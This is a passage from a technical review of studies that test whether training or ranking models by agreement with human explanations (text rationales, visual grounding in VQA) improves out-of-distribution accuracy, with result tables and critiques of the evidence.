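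*Global* attributions cover the whole network. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers, and input × gradient multiplies each input by its gradient. Ferreira and colleagues trained with both of these and with last-layer attention. They used other global methods only for checking, including DecompX, which splits every internal vector into contributions from the input words and follows those contributions through the network.

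The agreement score is the probability, in percent, that a random marked word has higher attribution than a random unmarked one, so chance is 50. The table shows agreement on SST-2 development sentences and F1, which is close to accuracy when the classes are balanced. The last column averages the four shifted test sets. "Constraint" rows are explained below.

| Training | Agreement, trained attribution | Agreement, DecompX | F1, SST-2 test | F1, shifted sets |
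|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | 57.5 | 94.4 | 90.1 |
| Penalty on last-layer attention | 78.6 | 57.8 | 94.3 | 91.0 |
| Penalty on rollout | 28.7 | 57.4 | 94.1 | 90.9 |
| Penalty on input × gradient | 53.8 | 57.6 | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Constraint on last-layer attention | 87.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 89.8 |
| Constraint on rollout | 89.1 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 88.1 |
| Constraint on input × gradient | 81.5 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 82.0 |

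The penalty on last-layer attention looks much more successful when agreement is measured with last-layer attention than with other measures. Agreement in that layer rose from 35.6 to 78.6, and F1 on the shifted sets rose by almost a point. Agreement in the layer just below rose only from 37 to 45, and it barely changed in lower layers or when measured with DecompX.

Comparing word rankings leads to the same conclusion. Under DecompX, the average rank correlation was 0.64 both between two ordinary models with different seeds and between an ordinary model and an attention-penalised one, so the penalty changed the ranking no more than a new seed would.

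Agreement did rise under one other global method, ALTI, from 59.0 to 64.5. With 15 seeds, that rise is too large to be noise, so the penalty may have slightly increased reliance on the marked words. Agreement rose far more, by 43 points, under the attribution method that the penalty targeted.

The rollout penalty raised agreement measured with rollout itself only slightly, from 27.9 to 28.7, yet F1 on the shifted sets rose by about as much as it did with the attention penalty. Greater reliance on the marked words is therefore unlikely to explain the gain.

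The attention penalty's largest gain was on Movies, from 91.0 to 93.1, but scores there varied so much between seeds that the difference could easily be chance. Only the smaller gain on Yelp, from 94.4 to 95.1, is reasonably clear. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the penalty mainly makes training less likely to produce a model that generalises badly. The drop in standard deviation on Movies, from 4.4 to 2.4 points, is consistent with this.

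### Forcing the model to use the marked words

With an ordinary penalty, a model can accept a poor explanation loss in exchange for better classification. Ferreira and colleagues removed that option by solving a constrained problem:

minimise L_class subject to L_expl ≤ b

They first trained models on the explanation loss alone to see how low it could go, then set b close to that value. Constraining last-layer attention still left DecompX agreement unchanged. Constraining rollout raised it from 57.5 to 81.3, because a model can't satisfy that constraint by adjusting one layer. This is the study's best evidence of a model actually relying more on the marked words.

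That model was also worse on every shifted set, where its average F1 fell by 2.0 points. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that agreement improves robustness. However, its F1 on SST-2 fell by 3.2 points, so it seems to be weaker in general rather than especially fragile under shift. The words outside the rationale probably carried useful information that the constraint made harder to use.

The constraint on input × gradient reduced F1 more under shift. F1 fell by 2.8 points on SST-2, but by 8.1 on the shifted sets and 15 on Movies. Some of this drop may come from unstable training, since only about one seed in three reached a low value for both losses.

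Ferreira and colleagues also tested whether the claim holds across models by plotting individual models. Neither agreement on SST-2 nor F1 on SST-2 predicted F1 on the shifted sets. Two of the shifted sets had rationales, and agreement measured on those sets did not predict F1 there either. Most of the models had similar F1 on SST-2, which makes any relationship harder to find. The study also covers only one task and one pretrained model.

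### ER-Test and a wider range of shifts

Earlier results looked better for explanation regularisation. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, evaluated it on three kinds of shift:

- **Unseen datasets** have the same task but different texts, such as product reviews for a model trained on film reviews.
- **Contrast sets** contain real examples that people have edited to change the meaning, such as "big dog" to "small dog". The main measure is consistency, the percentage of examples for which the model gets the original and all its edited versions right.
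- **Functional tests** use sentences built from templates to test one ability at a time, such as handling negation or typos.

Joshi and colleagues used the same type of transformer on sentiment and on natural language inference, where the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another. The table shows their results, in percentages, for two of the attributions they penalised, both with mean absolute error as the loss.

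| Test | Ordinary | Penalty on attention | Penalty on input × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, no shift (SST), accuracy | 94.2 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| Amazon reviews, accuracy | 90.7 | 92.2 | 92.0 |
| Yelp reviews, accuracy | 92.1 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
| Movies, accuracy | 89.8 | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| IMDb contrast set, consistency | 73.9 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| Inference, no shift (e-SNLI), F1 | 76.2 | 76.9 | 78.8 |
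| Inference, unseen dataset (MNLI), F1 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 52.4 |
| Inference contrast set, consistency | 16.8 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

The sentiment gains are large but would not have shown up in ordinary test accuracy. For inference, F1 on the unseen dataset rose by 4 to 6 points, but consistency on the contrast set hardly changed, so the models probably did not get much better at detecting changes in meaning. On the functional tests, most penalties on input × gradient lowered the failure rate, while penalties on attention had mixed results.

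These averages come from only three seeds. The ordinary models' accuracy on Movies had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, so a single bad run may explain much of the 6-point gain there. Ferreira and colleagues used the same kind of penalty with 15 seeds and found a gain of 2 points on Movies.

The experiments with fewer rationales also look noisy. Accuracy on Movies was 89.8% with no rationales, 92.4% when a random 5% of the training examples had them, 86.2% with 15%, 89.8% with 50% and 95.5% with all of them. If the rationales were teaching the model which words matter, we would expect a steadier rise. Joshi and colleagues also report that 30 minutes of marking rationales helped about as much as 24 hours of labelling new reviews. At the speed they measured, annotators can mark 16 rationales in 30 minutes. I would not expect 16 rationales to do much for a model with 1,000 training examples.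 The comparison may reflect the new labels, which came from different annotators than the original ones, more than the value of the rationales.

Rationales also did not have to be specific to each sentence. Joshi and colleagues replaced them with general lists of sentiment words, marking any word on a list as relevant. With the penalty on input × gradient, the lists gave 95.8% accuracy on Movies, against 95.5% with sentence-level rationales, and 83.5% consistency on the IMDb contrast set, against 81.5%. This suggests that closer agreement with a person's reading of each sentence adds little, though marking the right words may still help, since the lists also mark relevant features.

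A third type of attribution comes from a model trained to produce it, as in UNIREX. Joshi and colleagues did not optimise this model for faithfulness, so its attributions were only loosely tied to the classifier. Penalising them often lowered performance under shift, and in one version accuracy on Movies fell to 74.7%.

### Are text attributions still faithful after a shift?

An agreement score computed on new data is useful only if the attribution method still works on that data. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, tested five attribution methods on BERT classifiers. They used six review datasets and tested each classifier on its own domain and two others.

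They used the standard sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests, adjusted for the model's confidence on a blank input. Higher scores are better on both. Suppose the model's confidence in its answer is 0.9 on the full text, 0.8 on the top-ranked words alone, 0.6 on the text without those words and 0.5 on a blank input. Keeping only the top words lowers confidence by 0.1, while a blank input lowers it by 0.4, so normalised sufficiency is 1 − 0.1/0.4 = 0.75. Removing the top words lowers confidence by 0.3, so normalised comprehensiveness is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

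Faithfulness often appeared to improve under shift. For a classifier trained on Yelp, the sufficiency of input × gradient rose from 0.24 on Yelp reviews to 0.41 on SST sentences, but the sufficiency of randomly chosen words also rose, from 0.23 to 0.41. Random choices don't reflect how the classifier makes its predictions, so the rise must come from how it responds to shortened versions of the new texts.

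Two popular methods, input × gradient and integrated gradients, never beat random words by more than 0.04 on sufficiency across the 12 shifted tests. Without a shift, the margin was still only 0.01 to 0.07. The exception was scaled attention, which multiplies each attention weight by its gradient. It beat random words in every test, by 0.04 to 0.25 on sufficiency under shift. The weak results therefore come more from the choice of method than from the shift.

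*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification with Robustness Improvement* (2023) repeated this kind of test and found somewhat more positive results. Most attributions beat random ones both with and without a shift, and faithfulness was mostly lower under shift, as one would expect.

Even a faithful selection of words may not make a classifier robust. Chrysostomou and Aletras trained new classifiers on only the words an attribution method had selected, so the classifiers could use no others. When scaled attention selected the words from Yelp reviews, the new classifier's F1 on Yelp was 94.0, against 96.9 for one given the full text. On SST sentences, it was 59.3 against 86.8. This was an extreme case, and in several other tests the two were about equal.

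They had hoped faithfulness scores would predict which attribution method would produce the best of these restricted classifiers, but only 4 of the 36 correlations they calculated were statistically significant. Each correlation compared only five attribution methods plus, at most, a random baseline, so weaker relationships would have been easy to miss.

### Ranking models with ten examples

Attribution can also help to choose between finished models, without any special training. In *Assessing Out-of-Domain Language Model Performance from Few Examples*, Singhal, Forristal and colleagues (2023) imagined a developer with several models of similar ID accuracy and ten examples from the new domain. Labeling the ten examples and comparing the models' accuracy is imprecise, because the measured accuracy of a model that is right 80% of the time has a standard error of about 13 percentage points,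 and ties are common.

Their alternative starts with a guess about how models will fail. HANS is a test set for natural language inference that targets known shortcuts. In one example, the premise is "The manager knew the athlete mentioned the actor" and the hypothesis is "The manager knew the athlete". The hypothesis does not follow, because the manager may know only what the athlete said. But its words all appear in the premise in the same order, so a model that treats this overlap as entailment will get the example wrong.

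Singhal and colleagues call a number calculated from attributions to detect such a habit a *factor*. For this sentence, it is the total attribution on the words of the subsequence:

f(x) = Σ aₖ, over the words k in "The manager knew the athlete"

A model's score F is the average of f over the ten examples:

F = (1/10) × Σⱼ f(xⱼ)

The model with the higher F appears to follow the shortcut more, so the method predicts lower OOD accuracy for it. On the example above, three models had totals of 0.31, 0.253 and −0.04, which correctly ranks them from worst to best on HANS. Only the third model got the example right, so accuracy on this example could not separate the other two.

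To get models that differed in OOD accuracy, the researchers gave some of them small amounts of training data from the target domain. They then drew hundreds of samples of ten examples and counted how often each method ranked a pair of models correctly. They used three test sets:

- **HANS subsequence** contains examples like the one above. The factor compares attribution on the words that the two sentences share.
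- **HANS constituent** has hypotheses that form a complete clause of the premise, such as "The doctors ran" after "Unless the doctors ran, the lawyers encouraged the scientists". The factor is the attribution on the controlling word, here "Unless".
- **PAWS** asks whether two sentences mean the same when two words have changed places, as in "a good person to become bad" and "a bad person to become good". The factor is the average attribution on the swapped words.

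The table gives the percentage of correct rankings. The generic factors, such as the difference in total attribution between the two sentences, do not target a specific shortcut.

| Ranking method | PAWS | HANS subsequence | HANS constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ten examples | 88.7 | 90.6 | 81.6 |
| Hand-designed factor, SHAP | 91.4 | 91.3 | 87.1 |
| Hand-designed factor, LIME | 98.2 | 88.5 | 79.4 |
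| Hand-designed factor, integrated gradients | 85.6 | 85.8 | 79.2 |
| Best generic factor, SHAP | 74.3 | 69.2 | 75.2 |

With SHAP, the hand-designed factors did better than accuracy on all three sets, though by less than a point on HANS subsequence. But the researchers had chosen SHAP because it performed best in these tests. The factors did worse than accuracy on both HANS sets with LIME, and on all three sets with integrated gradients. A second hand-designed factor for PAWS, also based on the swapped words, reached only 76.2% with SHAP. A developer with ten examples would have no good way to know which combination of factor and attribution method to trust.

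There were also few models, with only four (six pairs) for PAWS. Resampling the examples does not show how the results would change with other models. The target-domain training was meant to fix the same weakness that the factors were designed to detect, which probably made the task easier than it would be in practice.

The subsequence factor differs from an agreement score because it measures agreement with a *wrong* reason. Its designer also has to know in advance which shortcut the new data will expose.

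A synthetic test in the same study is closer to a real agreement score. In its training sentences, the label always matched both a grammatical feature, such as an irregular past-tense verb, and the presence of the word "the". A model could use either and still perform perfectly on the training distribution. In the test data, only the grammatical feature gave the right label. The factor used the attribution on the relevant word and the two words on either side, with more attribution there predicting better performance.

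With LIME, this factor ranked 92.8%, 94.9% and 93.5% of model pairs correctly for three grammatical features, while few-shot accuracy, measured on ten examples, ranked 90.9%, 94.5% and 89.9% correctly. The factor helped most with similar models. For one pair with OOD accuracies of 95% and 98%, it always ranked the models correctly, while few-shot accuracy did so 58% of the time. With integrated gradients, the factor did worse than few-shot accuracy on all three features. So agreement with the right reason can predict OOD performance across models, at least when there are only two possible reasons, all models have the same ID accuracy and the attribution method suits the task.

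### Comparing different architectures

In each of those comparisons, all the models shared an architecture. Singhal and colleagues also compared three kinds of pretrained transformer, RoBERTa, ELECTRA and DeBERTa, on PAWS. The table shows how often each method ranked a pair correctly, with OOD accuracy in brackets. Both factors are generic and were calculated with SHAP.

| Pair, less accurate model first | Accuracy on ten examples | Difference in total attribution | Difference on shared words |
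|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa A (69.7%), ELECTRA (80.5%) | 77.4 | 99.8 | 0 |
| RoBERTa A (69.7%), DeBERTa (71.8%) | 54.6 | 100 | 0 |
| ELECTRA (80.5%), RoBERTa B (82.9%) | 55.2 | 0 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa (71.8%), RoBERTa B (82.9%) | 67.2 | 0 | 99.6 |
| DeBERTa (71.8%), ELECTRA (80.5%) | 64.4 | 88.0 | 15.0 |

The first factor almost always ranked RoBERTa below the other two architectures, which was correct for the weaker RoBERTa model but wrong for the stronger one. The second factor almost always ranked RoBERTa above them, which was correct only for the stronger model. Both factors seem to depend on the architecture and very little on robustness. The average attribution on swapped words, a hand-designed factor that was the best for PAWS among similar models, also did poorly, ranking ELECTRA and DeBERTa correctly only 17% of the time.

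Few-shot accuracy was often close to chance on these pairs, but it was never consistently wrong. Labelling more examples would make it more accurate, but would not correct a factor that consistently ranks the wrong architecture higher.

This is a particular concern for large language models, because a developer choosing between models from different companies is usually comparing different architectures, and these factors were least reliable in that situation. However, the classifiers in all of these studies are much smaller than large language models and mostly fine-tuned for a single task, so the results may not carry over.

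## Visual question answering

In visual question answering (VQA), a model receives a photograph and a question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and must give a short answer. It can often answer correctly without using the photograph. *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Wu and Mooney, 2019) reports that about 40% of questions beginning "what sport" have the answer "tennis". A model can therefore learn to say "tennis" whatever the picture contains. Researchers call this shortcut a language prior. A model that uses it has poor visual grounding, meaning it relies too little on the image regions the question is about.

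*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* introduced VQA-CP (for "changing priors") to expose this shortcut. It redistributes the questions of an existing dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and testing. For example, the most common answer to questions about sports might be "tennis" in training and "volleyball" in testing, so a model that ignores the picture will do badly.

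Most of the experiments below use a model called UpDn, short for "bottom-up top-down". An object detector draws boxes around things in the photograph and describes each box with a vector. UpDn weights the boxes by their relevance to the question and chooses an answer from a fixed list. An attribution therefore consists of one number per box.

### Early gains from human attention

Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, trained UpDn to rank the boxes as people do. The human data came from VQA-HAT, for which people received a blurred photograph and sharpened parts of it until they could answer the question. The human score for a box is

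s = E_in / (E_in + E_out)

where E_in and E_out are the average human attention inside and outside the box. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The model's score for a box is the gradient of the correct answer's score, summed over the box's vector.

For each pair of boxes that the model and people rank in opposite orders, HINT's loss adds the difference between the model's two scores. Suppose people rank the bananas above the market stall behind them, but the model scores the bananas 0.2 and the stall 0.5. This pair then adds 0.3 to the loss.

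Human attention maps covered only about 6% of the data, but accuracy rose from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP and from 62.9% to 63.4% on the standard dataset, where the priors do not change. For a model trained on the standard data, the rank correlation between the model's scores and human attention rose from −0.09 to 0.18. Selvaraju and colleagues concluded that better grounding makes models generalise better when the test distribution changes.

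Training UpDn's attention weights to match human attention did not help, leaving VQA-CP accuracy at 39.4%. The researchers attributed this to later layers being able to ignore what the attention selects. When they hid boxes one at a time, the resulting changes in the answer's score had a rank correlation of only 0.10 with attention weights, compared with 0.48 with gradients.

Wu and Mooney noticed a different problem, which is that a model can have its attribution on the right region and still give the wrong answer. When asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a common answer in training, although the attribution for the correct answer was on the banana. Their method, SCR, makes the correct answer more sensitive to an important box and wrong answers less sensitive to it.

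SCR's score on VQA-CP seemed to depend little on how the important objects were identified. It reached 49.5% with people's written explanations, 49.1% with human attention maps, and 48.5% with only the objects named in the question or answer, which required no extra human annotation.

### The random-annotation control

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) repeated both methods with deliberately bad annotations. One version reversed the human scores, so that training favoured the irrelevant boxes. Another gave every box a random score, and a third drew new random scores on every pass through the data.

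The table shows accuracy on the VQA-CP test set and agreement with human scores, measured by rank correlation. For comparison, ordinary UpDn had 40.1% accuracy and an agreement of 0.01.

| Annotations used in training | HINT, accuracy | HINT, agreement | SCR, accuracy | SCR, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 0.10 | 49.1% | 0.03 |
| Reversed | 48.0% | −0.00 | 49.2% | 0.06 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 0.05 | 49.1% | −0.03 |
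| Random, redrawn | 48.1% | 0.06 | 49.2% | −0.04 |

Accuracy rose by eight or nine points whatever the annotations contained. The differences between versions of the same method were not statistically significant, and any two versions were both right or both wrong on about 90% or more of the questions. The agreement scores varied but did not predict accuracy. SCR's agreement with people was even higher after training on reversed annotations than on real ones.

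This control rules out the explanation that HINT and SCR raised accuracy by pointing the model to the right regions. Human annotations could still be useful, since another method might make better use of them. HINT's agreement was highest when it was trained with real annotations, so they probably improved its grounding a little. Even then, for 70% of its correct answers, the box with the highest attribution was not among the three most relevant boxes.

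Shrestha and colleagues think the methods work by weakening the model's language prior. "No" is more common than "yes" in the VQA-CP training data, but less common in the test data, so a model that answers "no" less often will score higher. HINT raised accuracy on yes/no questions from 41.1% to 65.2%, but only from 12.0% to 13.8% on questions with numerical answers and from 47.2% to 47.5% on the rest. Better grounding would have helped more with the numerical questions, since counting objects surely requires the picture.

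Accuracy on the training data also fell, from 84.0% to 73.9% for HINT. The researchers then tried to produce the same effect without any annotations, using

L = BCE(p, answers) + λ × BCE(p, 0)

where p holds the model's scores for all possible answers and BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard classification loss. The second term pushes every score toward zero, including the correct answer's. Applied to a fixed 1% of the training data, it gave 48.9% on the VQA-CP test set. Agreement was −0.11, lower than for any model in the table.

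### VisFIS

Ying and colleagues later found that human annotations can help after all. They tested on three datasets:

- **CLEVR-XAI** has computer-generated scenes and questions, with exact masks of the relevant objects.
- **GQA-101k** has real photographs and generated questions, with boxes around the relevant objects.
- **VQA-HAT** has real photographs, questions written by people, and the attention maps that HINT used.

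They changed the answer priors in each dataset much as VQA-CP does. They grouped questions by their opening words, put 80% of each group in one pool and 20% in the other, and trained on only one pool. Part of that pool served as the ID test set, and the other pool as the OOD test set.

VisFIS adds four objectives to the ordinary classification loss. "Hiding" a box here means replacing its vector with −1s.

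- **Sufficiency.** With the unmarked boxes hidden, the model should still give the correct answer. The loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on this reduced input.
- **Uncertainty.** With the marked boxes hidden, the model should give every answer the same probability. The loss is KL(uniform, f(x_unmarked)), which is zero when the output f is uniform.
- **Invariance.** Unmarked boxes should have no attribution. The loss is Σ|aᵢ| over those boxes, after scaling the attributions to unit length.
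- **Alignment.** Attributions should be proportional to the human scores. The objective rewards cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 when they are exactly proportional.

Only invariance and alignment use attribution. The other two train the model's behaviour directly.

The table gives UpDn's accuracy, in percent. "Random hiding" trains on inputs with random boxes hidden and needs no annotations.

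| Training | CLEVR-XAI, ID | CLEVR-XAI, OOD | GQA-101k, ID | GQA-101k, OOD | VQA-HAT, ID | VQA-HAT, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.4 | 36.8 | 51.8 | 31.8 | 37.5 | 28.8 |
| Random hiding | 71.7 | 39.1 | 51.6 | 31.7 | 38.0 | 29.3 |
| VisFIS | 72.8 | 43.8 | 54.8 | 34.9 | 38.8 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random annotations | 69.7 | 33.3 | 49.8 | 29.9 | 37.2 | 27.5 |

VisFIS improved accuracy on all three datasets, but the gains disappeared when the annotations were random. HINT and SCR improved accuracy little or not at all in these tests, and HINT's OOD accuracy on VQA-HAT was lower than the ordinary model's. VisFIS raised the OOD accuracy of LXMERT, a stronger transformer model, from 73.8% to 74.8% on CLEVR-XAI.

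The seven-point gain on CLEVR-XAI is probably larger than one should expect. On three other random splits of that dataset, VisFIS beat ordinary training by 2.4, 2.6 and 3.4 points. The ordinary model's OOD accuracy was between 50% and 59% on those splits, compared with 37% on the main one.

The effect of random annotations also depends on which objective receives them. On CLEVR-XAI, Ying and colleagues used random annotations for one objective at a time and kept the human annotations for the other three. OOD accuracy fell from 43.8% to 36.7% with random annotations for sufficiency, to 39.6% for alignment and to 41.9% for uncertainty. It rose slightly, to 44.2%, for invariance. Invariance resembles the penalties that GradMask and Ross and colleagues use on images, so a gain from such a penalty may not depend on marking the right regions.

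Random annotations for sufficiency are worse than uninformative, though, because they teach the model to guess from the question. They always hide the same boxes for a given question, often the ones the question is about, and training still rewards the model for the right answer. The seven-point drop therefore overstates how much the human annotations add, and the 4.7-point advantage over random hiding is a better estimate.

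### Better accuracy with lower agreement

Agreement and accuracy are only loosely connected when the model is trained on each objective separately. These figures are averages for UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, with agreement measured as a rank correlation.

| Objective added | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 36.8% | 0.29 |
| Alignment | 72.0% | 41.6% | 0.37 |
| Invariance | 71.4% | 38.9% | 0.29 |
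| Sufficiency | 71.9% | 40.9% | 0.16 |
| Uncertainty | 71.3% | 38.3% | 0.09 |
| All four (VisFIS) | 72.8% | 43.8% | 0.23 |

Alignment raised both agreement and OOD accuracy, as the training form of the claim predicts. But sufficiency raised OOD accuracy almost as much while agreement fell by nearly half. VisFIS had the best OOD accuracy but lower agreement than the ordinary model, so a developer who chose by agreement would have picked a model with OOD accuracy seven points lower.

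However, the two models' attributions were not equally faithful. When the researchers kept only the boxes with the highest attribution, the ordinary model's confidence in its answer fell by 35 points, while VisFIS's did not fall. Part of this difference must come from VisFIS having trained on inputs with hidden boxes. Still, it suggests that the ordinary model's higher agreement came partly from attributions that did not describe the model well.

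### Do the measures predict OOD accuracy across models?

The same study contains the most direct test of whether right-for-the-right-reasons (RRR) metrics help to choose between models. Ying and colleagues measured three behavioural metrics on ID data. They need human annotations but no attribution:

- **RRR-Sufficiency** is accuracy when only the marked boxes are visible.
- **RRR-Invariance** is how often the answer stays the same when a random number of unmarked boxes join the marked ones.
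- **RRR-Uncertainty** is the model's average confidence when only the unmarked boxes are visible. Lower is better.

They fitted statistical models that predict OOD accuracy from these metrics, from ID accuracy, or from both. For UpDn on CLEVR-XAI, they repeatedly fitted them to 90 trained models and tested them on 10 others. In the other settings, they fitted them to 40 and tested them on 5. The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual OOD accuracy on the held-out models.

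| Predictor | UpDn, CLEVR-XAI | UpDn, GQA-101k | UpDn, VQA-HAT | LXMERT, CLEVR-XAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR-Sufficiency | 0.333 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.553 |
| RRR-Invariance | 0.157 | 0.526 | 0.148 | 0.160 |
| RRR-Uncertainty | 0.021 | 0.459 | 0.530 | 0.024 |
| ID accuracy | 0.863 | 0.859 | 0.850 | 0.898 |
| ID accuracy + all three RRR metrics | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.846 | 0.859 |
| ID accuracy + agreement and faithfulness | 0.861 | 0.873 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
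| ID accuracy + average confidence | 0.907 | 0.876 | 0.866 | 0.858 |

Some of the RRR metrics have respectable correlations on their own, especially on real photographs, but they add almost no predictive power beyond ID accuracy. Adding them made the prediction slightly worse in three of the four settings and slightly better on GQA-101k, where a change of 0.016 is weak evidence of a real contribution because only five models were left out each time. The model's average confidence, which requires no annotations, was more useful for UpDn.

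A slightly worse prediction can result from overfitting caused by the extra metrics, so it helps to check the fit to the 90 models themselves. Adding the three RRR metrics raised the correlation there from 0.870 to 0.874. In a linear fit, that is about 3% of the variation left unexplained by ID accuracy, roughly what three columns of random numbers would be expected to explain.

The agreement score, which is separate from these three measures, did no better. Across the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI, average agreement had a correlation of only 0.14 ± 0.19 with test accuracy in general, not just OOD accuracy. Adding agreement and two faithfulness scores to ID accuracy gave 0.861, compared with 0.863 without them.

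The study published averages for ten training objectives, including the six in the earlier table. Across the ten, the correlation between agreement and OOD accuracy is 0.37, but it falls to −0.04 after controlling for ID accuracy. Ten averages are too few for a precise estimate, but they are consistent with agreement adding no information about OOD accuracy beyond what ID accuracy provides.

These models are more alike than the ones a developer might have to choose between. Within each column, they share an architecture and differ mainly in random seed and training objective. Both architectures also receive images as detected boxes, whereas many current vision-language models use patches of the image itself. Testing patch-based models on the same data would be difficult, because a model pretrained on a large part of the public internet may well have been trained on the questions in any public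 OOD test. Ying and colleagues had a similar problem with LXMERT, which they used only on CLEVR-XAI because its pretraining had included the other two datasets.

### When agreement tracks single answers

Agreement was much more informative about single answers, provided the explanation was faithful. Ying and colleagues took 4 million ID and OOD predictions from the UpDn models on CLEVR-XAI and sorted them by the faithfulness of their explanations. On the sufficiency test, for example, confidence fell by less than one percentage point in the best group when only the top boxes remained, and by at least 25 in the worst. They then fitted a curve for each group to predict from the agreement score whether an answer was correct.

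For the most faithful explanations, the predicted chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% at the lowest agreement to about 90% at the highest. For unfaithful explanations, agreement had essentially no relation to correctness. The pattern was similar for ID and OOD data, and weaker on the other datasets and with LXMERT. This makes sense because agreement scores can be used to identify what a model relied on only if the explanation is faithful.

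According to the study, the average score fails to identify the better model because models with low average agreement tend to have unfaithful explanations exactly where agreement is low. In these models, 51% of the low-agreement answers were in the worst faithfulness group, and many of them were correct anyway. In models with middling average agreement, 85% of the low-agreement answers had highly faithful explanations, and these answers were often wrong. Low agreement is therefore a sign of error in the middling models but nearly meaningless in the low-average ones, and averaging mixes the two.

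To rely on the single-answer result, a user needs a human mask for every new question and a faithfulness test for every explanation. That may be reasonable for auditing a few hundred answers, but it is much less practical for a deployed system, because a person who marks the relevant objects has usually seen enough to answer the question.

### A grounding measure without attribution

Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, avoid the faithfulness problem by testing behaviour on each question. Their measure, FPVG, runs the model three times: with all objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. The model counts as well grounded on a question if

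answer(all) = answer(relevant) and answer(all) ≠ answer(irrelevant)

The first condition alone would not be enough, because a model that ignores the picture gives the same answer all three times and so passes it. Such a model fails the second condition. The measure does not depend on whether an answer is correct, so every answer falls into one of four categories: grounded and correct, grounded and wrong, ungrounded and correct, or ungrounded and wrong.

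Reich and colleagues trained six systems on GQA-101k. MAC and MMN reason in several steps, and VLR is a symbolic system designed for strong grounding. The table gives medians over five runs, except for VLR, which is deterministic.

| System | Well-grounded answers, ID | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn | 17.5% | 51.4% | 30.8% |
| UpDn with HINT | 18.1% | 51.3% | 31.3% |
| UpDn with VisFIS | 25.1% | 53.3% | 33.4% |
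| MAC | 15.4% | 52.1% | 31.3% |
| MMN | 18.7% | 52.3% | 36.5% |
| VLR | 37.6% | 55.6% | 56.4% |

Across the six models, the grounding share has a correlation of 0.93 with OOD accuracy, but so does ID accuracy. Both correlations depend heavily on VLR. Without it, they fall to 0.36 for grounding and 0.52 for ID accuracy. MMN was also less well grounded than VisFIS, yet its OOD accuracy was three points higher.

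Within each system, however, grounded answers were more often correct than ungrounded ones, and the gap was larger under shift. Converting the reported ratios of correct to incorrect answers into accuracy, UpDn scored 57% on ID questions when its answers were grounded and 53% when they were not. On OOD questions, the figures were 44% and 30%. The model's language prior can produce correct answers to ID questions without grounding, but it leads to errors once the usual answers change.

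By the same figures, most of VisFIS's OOD accuracy gain over UpDn came from better accuracy within the grounded and ungrounded categories, rather than from a larger share of well-grounded answers. That share was about six points higher for VisFIS, which would have raised overall accuracy by only 0.8 points if accuracy within each category had stayed the same. The ratios imply a total gain of about 2.7 points.

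### When the relevant object is missing

The training methods and the scores assume that the model's input contains the object a question is about. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) checked this on GQA-CP-large, a bigger dataset with changed priors. The object detector often missed an object or gave it the wrong name or attributes, so the input contained all the relevant information for only 30% of the training questions.

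The annotations had a related fault, because the usual procedure marks a detected box as relevant if it overlaps a relevant object enough, whatever the box's vector describes. If a question is about a cow and the detector mislabels the box around it, training rewards the model for relying on a vector that doesn't describe a cow. An average of 5.4 boxes per question counted as relevant by overlap alone, but only 2.6 did when the content also had to match. An agreement score based on overlap alone can therefore penalise a model for correctly ignoring a useless box.

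Reich and Schultz tested the methods on better training inputs, which they "infused" with the missing information by correcting wrong descriptions and adding missing objects. The test inputs still came from the detector. With ordinary training inputs, VisFIS improved OOD accuracy from 43.2% to 44.1%. With infused inputs and content-matched marks, it improved accuracy from 45.4% to 48.7% overall, and from 62.5% to 68.8% on test questions with complete information. Aligning attention weights, which had failed in the HINT study, also helped when the training inputs were infused.

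ID accuracy barely reflected these gains. On infused inputs, it was 61.2% without VisFIS and 61.3% with it. Across all 14 combinations of method and input that the study lists for UpDn, ID and OOD accuracy have a correlation of −0.31, mainly because infusion raised OOD accuracy while leaving ID accuracy flat or slightly lower. The correlation of 0.86 between ID and OOD accuracy in the VisFIS study holds for models trained on the same kind of input.

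These results make a useful grounding measure more plausible than the VisFIS study did, but they do not show that an agreement score would have picked the better models. Infusion also requires a full, correct description of each training image.

### Tests that a model can pass without grounding

The correlations may also be weak because the OOD tests do not require grounding. Changing the answer priors removes one shortcut but can leave others in place. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* makes this objection to VQA-CP and proposes several test sets, each with a different shift. In *Beyond Question-Based Biases*, Dancette, Cadène and colleagues (2021) looked for shortcuts that combine the question with the image, and found that existing debiasing methods were largely ineffective against them.

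In *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz treat grounding as a basic requirement of the task. On this view, correct answers without grounding are a sign of shortcuts, and an ideal OOD test would produce none. They examined four OOD tests and found that models could pass them without grounding. Similarly, the FPVG figures that Reich and colleagues report for GQA-101k imply that about three quarters of UpDn's correct OOD answers were poorly grounded.

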